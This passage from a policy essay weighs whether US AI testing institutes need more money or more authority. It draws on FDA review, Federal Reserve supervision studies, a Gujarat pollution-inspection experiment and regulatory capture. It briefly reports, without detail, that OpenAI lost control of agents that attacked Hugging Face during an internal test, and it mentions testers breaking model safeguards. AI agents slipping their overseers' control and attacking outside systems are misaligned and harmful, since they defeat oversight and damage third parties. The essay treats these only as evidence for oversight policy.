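Drug companies also have to supply the evidence. The FDA reviews full reports of clinical studies and does not test drugs itself, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. By the time the ten-month review period starts, a company has usually spent years on trials whose plans the agency has seen. An AI testing institute has to produce much of its own evidence in the weeks it has with a model. Carpenter's figure of 3.3 months per 100 staff therefore applies to checking other people's experiments, and is of little use for estimating how many staff are needed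 to run them.

Finally, a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval. A warning added ten years later still protects the people taking the drug, and researchers can follow it for 16 years to find out whether its review was good enough. An AI developer can give a released model new tools or change its safeguards at any time. By the time anyone had collected two years of accident data, most customers would be using a successor.

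## Does a larger regulator oversee better?

At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte said that OpenAI's loss of control over agents that attacked Hugging Face "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reports. He wants to increase the US center's budget tenfold from its current $10 million a year. But the attack began during a test inside OpenAI, where the center had no staff and no right to send any. A tenfold budget would have paid for many more testers, but it would not have given the center that right.

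People who agree that government oversight of AI is weak still disagree about what to fix first, and some think a larger regulator would do more harm than good.

### Four views of what holds oversight back

Obernolte's allies think the center has the right job but too little money to do it. In an April letter to House appropriators, published by ARI, groups, companies and universities gave a reason to fund the center before giving anyone new powers. They called technical standards, test methods and objective evaluation "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework". On this view, the power to block dangerous models is of little use until someone can measure how dangerous they are.

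The idea also has supporters on the right. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, says the center "has the right focus but needs more capacity". The Institute for Progress, a think tank that also signed the April letter, listed the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives the center and estimated the resources they require. It argues that some important questions about AI go unanswered because nobody has the means to study them.

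Transformer's article argues that authority and influence matter most. It says even a budget on the British scale might not give the center the authority to do its job, because neither developers nor other federal officials have to listen to it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million a year the center could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". He still sees some value in more funding and would like the United States to be able to do what UK AISI does.

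UK AISI has no legal powers either, yet Transformer credits it with more influence across government, partly through its work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An office can therefore gain influence through partners without a new law. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the US center to the Department of Energy, State or War because the Commerce Department mainly promotes growth, which can conflict with safety. H.R. 9363 would order a study of moving the center out of NIST but keeping it within Commerce.

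The critics who spoke to the Associated Press are more concerned about who controls the findings. The White House can stop a large office from publishing as easily as a small one. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that in the week after Trump signed the June order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". He also thinks letting companies police their own models weakens independent checks.

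Independence from the White House can conflict with independence from industry. The center's most useful ally against political pressure was OpenAI, whose models it tests. While Cairncross was restricting the center, OpenAI was talking to officials about preserving the center's power.

David Sacks opposes heavy review, whoever runs it. Shortly before the June order he wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (The Straits Times, *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*). By September he was arguing that product liability should discipline AI companies in place of an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under product liability, a company pays for harm its product causes, so the government needs courts but hardly any testers. This works best for harms that victims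 can trace to a model and that the company can afford to compensate. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to guard against the very largest disasters.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the order could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, he argues that a secret review cannot give the public a second opinion on a company's claims, which is the purpose of an evaluation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators are competent, or whether a company passed because of its political connections. He also asks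 whether a developer would still be liable for the damage if the government failed to catch its false safety claim. If it would not, government review could weaken the remedy Sacks prefers.

Londoño objects to secrecy and discretion, but those objections don't rule out a large office that publishes its criteria. Dean Ball, the author of Hyperdimensional, argued in 2025 for increasing the center's funding while keeping its role nonregulatory. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to understand AI research better but oppose any new regulatory apparatus that officials or companies are likely to misuse.

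If Congress gave the center $100 million a year and changed nothing else, Obernolte would expect more tests and more discoveries. Transformer's argument implies that officials would often ignore the discoveries, and the critics of White House control would expect the White House to suppress the embarrassing ones. Sacks would expect slower releases. Who is right depends on whether the government can hire the extra testers, whether they find dangers that developers missed, and whether anyone changes a decision as a result.

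### What extra testers find

UK AISI's record shows that outside testers find things developers missed. This is good evidence for having a testing institute, but weaker evidence about how large it should be.

Comparing the British and American offices does not show whether a larger regulator oversees better. UK AISI has more money and has published more findings, but its steadier leadership, close ties to the intelligence agencies and greater freedom to publish could each explain part of the difference. A better test would be for both offices to record how many hours each finding took and whether the developer already knew about it. If the last thousand hours of testing uncovered only known flaws, the office would be large enough for that kind of testing.

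Two results from AI testing suggest that resources matter. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the Erdős problems when Epoch AI spent more on the attempts. UK AISI needed far more effort to break a newer model's safeguards than an older one's. An office with a fixed staff would find fewer flaws in the newer model, even if the remaining flaws were just as dangerous.

Neither result shows that more testing makes the public safer. Showing that would require data on the harm caused by many models that had received different amounts of testing, and nobody has such data. The best available evidence on this question comes from banking.

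### What closer supervision does for banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, records how many hours its supervisors spend on each bank. Researchers can compare those hours with the bank's later losses, but a simple comparison is misleading because supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, which can make supervision appear to cause the trouble.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used geography to get around this. The Fed supervises banks through twelve regional districts and gives extra attention to the largest banks in each. Two banks of the same size can therefore receive different amounts of supervision because one is the biggest in its district and the other has bigger neighbors. The researchers matched banks at the top of their district with banks elsewhere that were not at the top but were similar in size, share of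 local deposits, complexity, types of lending and other characteristics.

The banks that got more attention took less risk. In the 2019 version of the paper, Hirtle and colleagues report that these banks had a roughly 15–25% lower share of non-performing loans, on which borrowers have stopped paying as agreed. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of earnings. The researchers equate that with 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. Risk fell more in downturns, when a failing bank does the most damage.

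The extra attention did not make the banks less profitable or significantly slow their growth. That counts against the general claim that closer oversight holds companies back. But it is weak evidence against Sacks's worry, because banks keep operating while they are supervised, whereas a pre-release review can delay a product.

The matching may have missed relevant differences between banks. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully measure local competition or a bank's franchise value, and that they did not observe the quality of supervision. The largest bank in a region might be more cautious for reasons unrelated to the Fed. The study also does not identify what supervisors did to reduce the risk. Supervisors' questions might have given a bank's own risk managers more weight in arguments with colleagues who wanted to lend more. Something similar could happen at an AI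 developer if its safety staff knew that an outside official would ask about the same problem they were raising.

### Where the hours go

In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) studied what happens when supervisors are scarce and must choose among banks. They built a mathematical model in which supervisors divide a fixed number of hours to keep banks out of trouble, giving more weight to the banks they care about most. They then fitted the model to the Fed's actual supervisory hours.

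To separate the effect of supervision from the tendency to supervise weak banks more, they used three sources of variation in supervisory hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. First, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more. Second, small, simple banks with good ratings can go two years between examinations, so their hours rise and fall on a schedule. Third, the largest banks in a district get extra attention, a source of variation the researchers took from Hirtle and colleagues. Because the two studies share this third source, they are not entirely separate confirmations.

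In the 2021 version of their paper, Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress means that the bank fails or gets a failing rating from its supervisors. For the banks with the worst ratings, they estimate a drop of 8 percentage points.

After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Fed's supervisory staff grew by roughly half. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if the Fed had entered the crisis with its 2014 resources, bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath. Their rough calculation suggests that extra supervisors are worth their cost, although the estimate implies that even a much larger staff would not have prevented the crisis.

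How supervisors used their time mattered too. After the crisis, the share of hours spent on smaller banks fell by about half. Risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so average risk went up. The shift may still have been justified, since the failure of one giant bank can do more damage than the failure of many small ones. Eisenbach and colleagues do not judge whether it was. They also found that supervisors spent less time on risky banks than would have minimized the average chance of distress, even though the riskiest banks got more than three times as many hours as the safest.

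They estimate that supervising a bank that is 10% larger takes only about 6% more resources. At that rate, a bank ten times as large takes about four times the resources. If the same relationship held for AI developers, the thirteenfold growth in Anthropic's revenue over a year would call for nearly five times as much oversight. The comparison is loose because a bank's size is measured by its assets and its risks grow with its lending, whereas a developer can sell one model to any number of customers. It still suggests that a regulator's budget can grow much more slowly than the industry without weakening oversight, though perhaps it cannot stay flat.

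Five of the six researchers behind the two studies worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. Their views are their own, but readers may want evidence from elsewhere. Hirtle and colleagues cite separate work suggesting that banks took more risk and earned less after nearby supervisory offices closed.

The bigger difficulty is applying the results to AI. Bank supervisors have continuous access to a bank's internal records and managers. If the bank ignores a private warning, they can restrict its growth, block its dividends or fine it. That access and those powers back up each extra hour they spend on supervision. The US center and UK AISI have nothing comparable, so the banking studies are better evidence for enlarging the EU AI Office than for enlarging a testing institute.

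### Twice the inspections, slightly more compliance

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gave a less encouraging result. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, which could already close a polluting plant or turn off its utilities. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, the sample included 960 highly polluting plants. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to extra inspections and compared them with the other 479. Each of the 481 got at least one inspection early in the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average.

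According to the 2014 version of the paper by Duflo and colleagues, the extra money made plants in the first group more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But they complied only slightly more often.

The researchers think the extra inspections had a weak effect because they were poorly targeted. The regulator normally chose which plants to visit, so half the plants got less than one inspection a year while the dirtiest might get ten. The experiment assigned the extra visits at random, and many went to plants with little to find. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the regulator had poor information about who was polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

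The experiment therefore tested extra inspections that inspectors had not chosen themselves, and a regulator free to direct the new visits would probably have achieved more. It still shows that an office can double its visible output and hardly change the outcome. Counting evaluations can mislead in the same way, because an AI office that tests 40 harmless updates has a higher count than one that spends the year on the two models most likely to cause harm.

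With only a few frontier developers, a regulator can easily choose which company to examine, but it is harder to choose the right model and the right moment. Reviews just before launch come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing, so staff added to those reviews could be misallocated.

### Whether findings change decisions

Evidence from banking gives some support to the case for legal power. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes a study by Delis and others in which banks became less risky after public enforcement actions such as cease-and-desist orders. But extra inspections by Gujarat's regulator made little difference even though it had severe powers, so legal power seems to help most when the regulator also knows where to use it.

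In AI, testing institutes' findings do change small decisions, such as how a developer repairs a weak safeguard, because the company also wants the fix. They have less influence on large decisions, such as whether to delay a launch, because a delay costs the developer money. Public cases in which an institute's findings stopped a release are hard to find, and the US center's tests apparently had little influence in the dispute over Mythos and Fable.

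Direct evidence therefore supports Transformer's argument, though most of it comes from one chaotic episode. Money and authority also depend on each other more than the debate suggests. An office needs its own testers to check what developers tell it, and it needs authority to make developers act when persuasion fails. Congress could reasonably increase the center's budget first, because good testers are useful even without new powers, and assembling a team of them takes longer than a law takes to come into force. The worst order would be to give officials the power to block releases before they have the staff to use it fairly, which would confirm Londoño's fears.

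The argument for independence also has direct support, because the White House stopped the center's public reports and nobody has shown that security required this. But there is no public evidence that officials have altered a finding. The fear that they will is based on their opportunity to do so and on experience in other fields.

### Capture and the pay gap

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. An industry has much to gain from a friendly regulator and will work hard to get one, while each member of the public has too little at stake to follow the details. Capture can happen without bribery if officials depend on companies for information, spend most of their working lives among the companies' staff, and gradually come to share their view of what is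 reasonable.

The pay gap between regulators and developers can weaken oversight. Suppose a tester at UK AISI earns the top salary of about $195,000 and might later earn $800,000 at a developer, about four times as much. The $800,000 is invented but plausible. A tester who hopes to make that move has a reason not to annoy a future employer, and may soften a borderline judgment without ever discussing a job.

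The hope of a job with a developer can also make testers more rigorous, because developers want to hire people who can break models, and finding a serious flaw is an excellent way to show that skill. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. A trick that gets past a safeguard either works or does not, so it is hard to play down. Whether a company's safety plan is adequate is much more a matter of opinion, so an official can be lenient without anyone noticing. Capture would therefore be a greater danger for offices that mainly read developers' documents, such as the EU AI Office, than for teams that attack models.

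Staff movement also weakens an office simply by leaving it with fewer people. Eisenbach and colleagues cite research by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi showing that the net flow of staff from banking authorities to private firms rises in good times. Supervisors are then scarcest at the end of a boom, when banks may have taken on the most risk. Frontier AI developers are in a boom now and hiring fast.

The main reply to worries about capture is that regulators also hire from the industry. The US center's head of AI safety and several of UK AISI's leaders came from frontier developers, and an office that refused to hire such people would have trouble understanding what it was testing. They know which internal records to ask for and which reassuring answers to doubt. Hirtle and colleagues considered whether banks influence their supervisors and get more lenient treatment. If that had been the main effect,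 the banks with the most supervisory contact should have been riskier, but they were safer. Some capture may still have occurred, but it did not cancel out the benefit of supervision.

No published study measures how job moves affect AI testing, so arguments on both sides about capture rest on theory and evidence from other industries. Hiring difficulties are much better documented. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, attributes them to pay caps, slow recruitment and divestment rules, which can require officials to sell shares that create a conflict of interest. Higher pay would ease recruitment and reduce the temptation to leave. Looser divestment rules would bring in more people from developers, but some would then be testing companies whose shares they own.

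The institute also proposes a part-time reserve of technical experts. If its members kept their jobs in industry, the government would get current knowledge cheaply, but they would have the most direct conflict of interest. They could safely build test tasks and tools, but someone else would have to judge models made by their employers and their employers' competitors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research center, which would work for the government but sit outside the normal civil service. It could compete with industry for staff while remaining independent of commercial interests. It could hardly match the value of the shares AI developers offer employees, but UK AISI has recruited well at salaries far below the industry's. A regulator can lose some candidates to industry as long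 as it keeps enough experienced staff for long enough to train their replacements.
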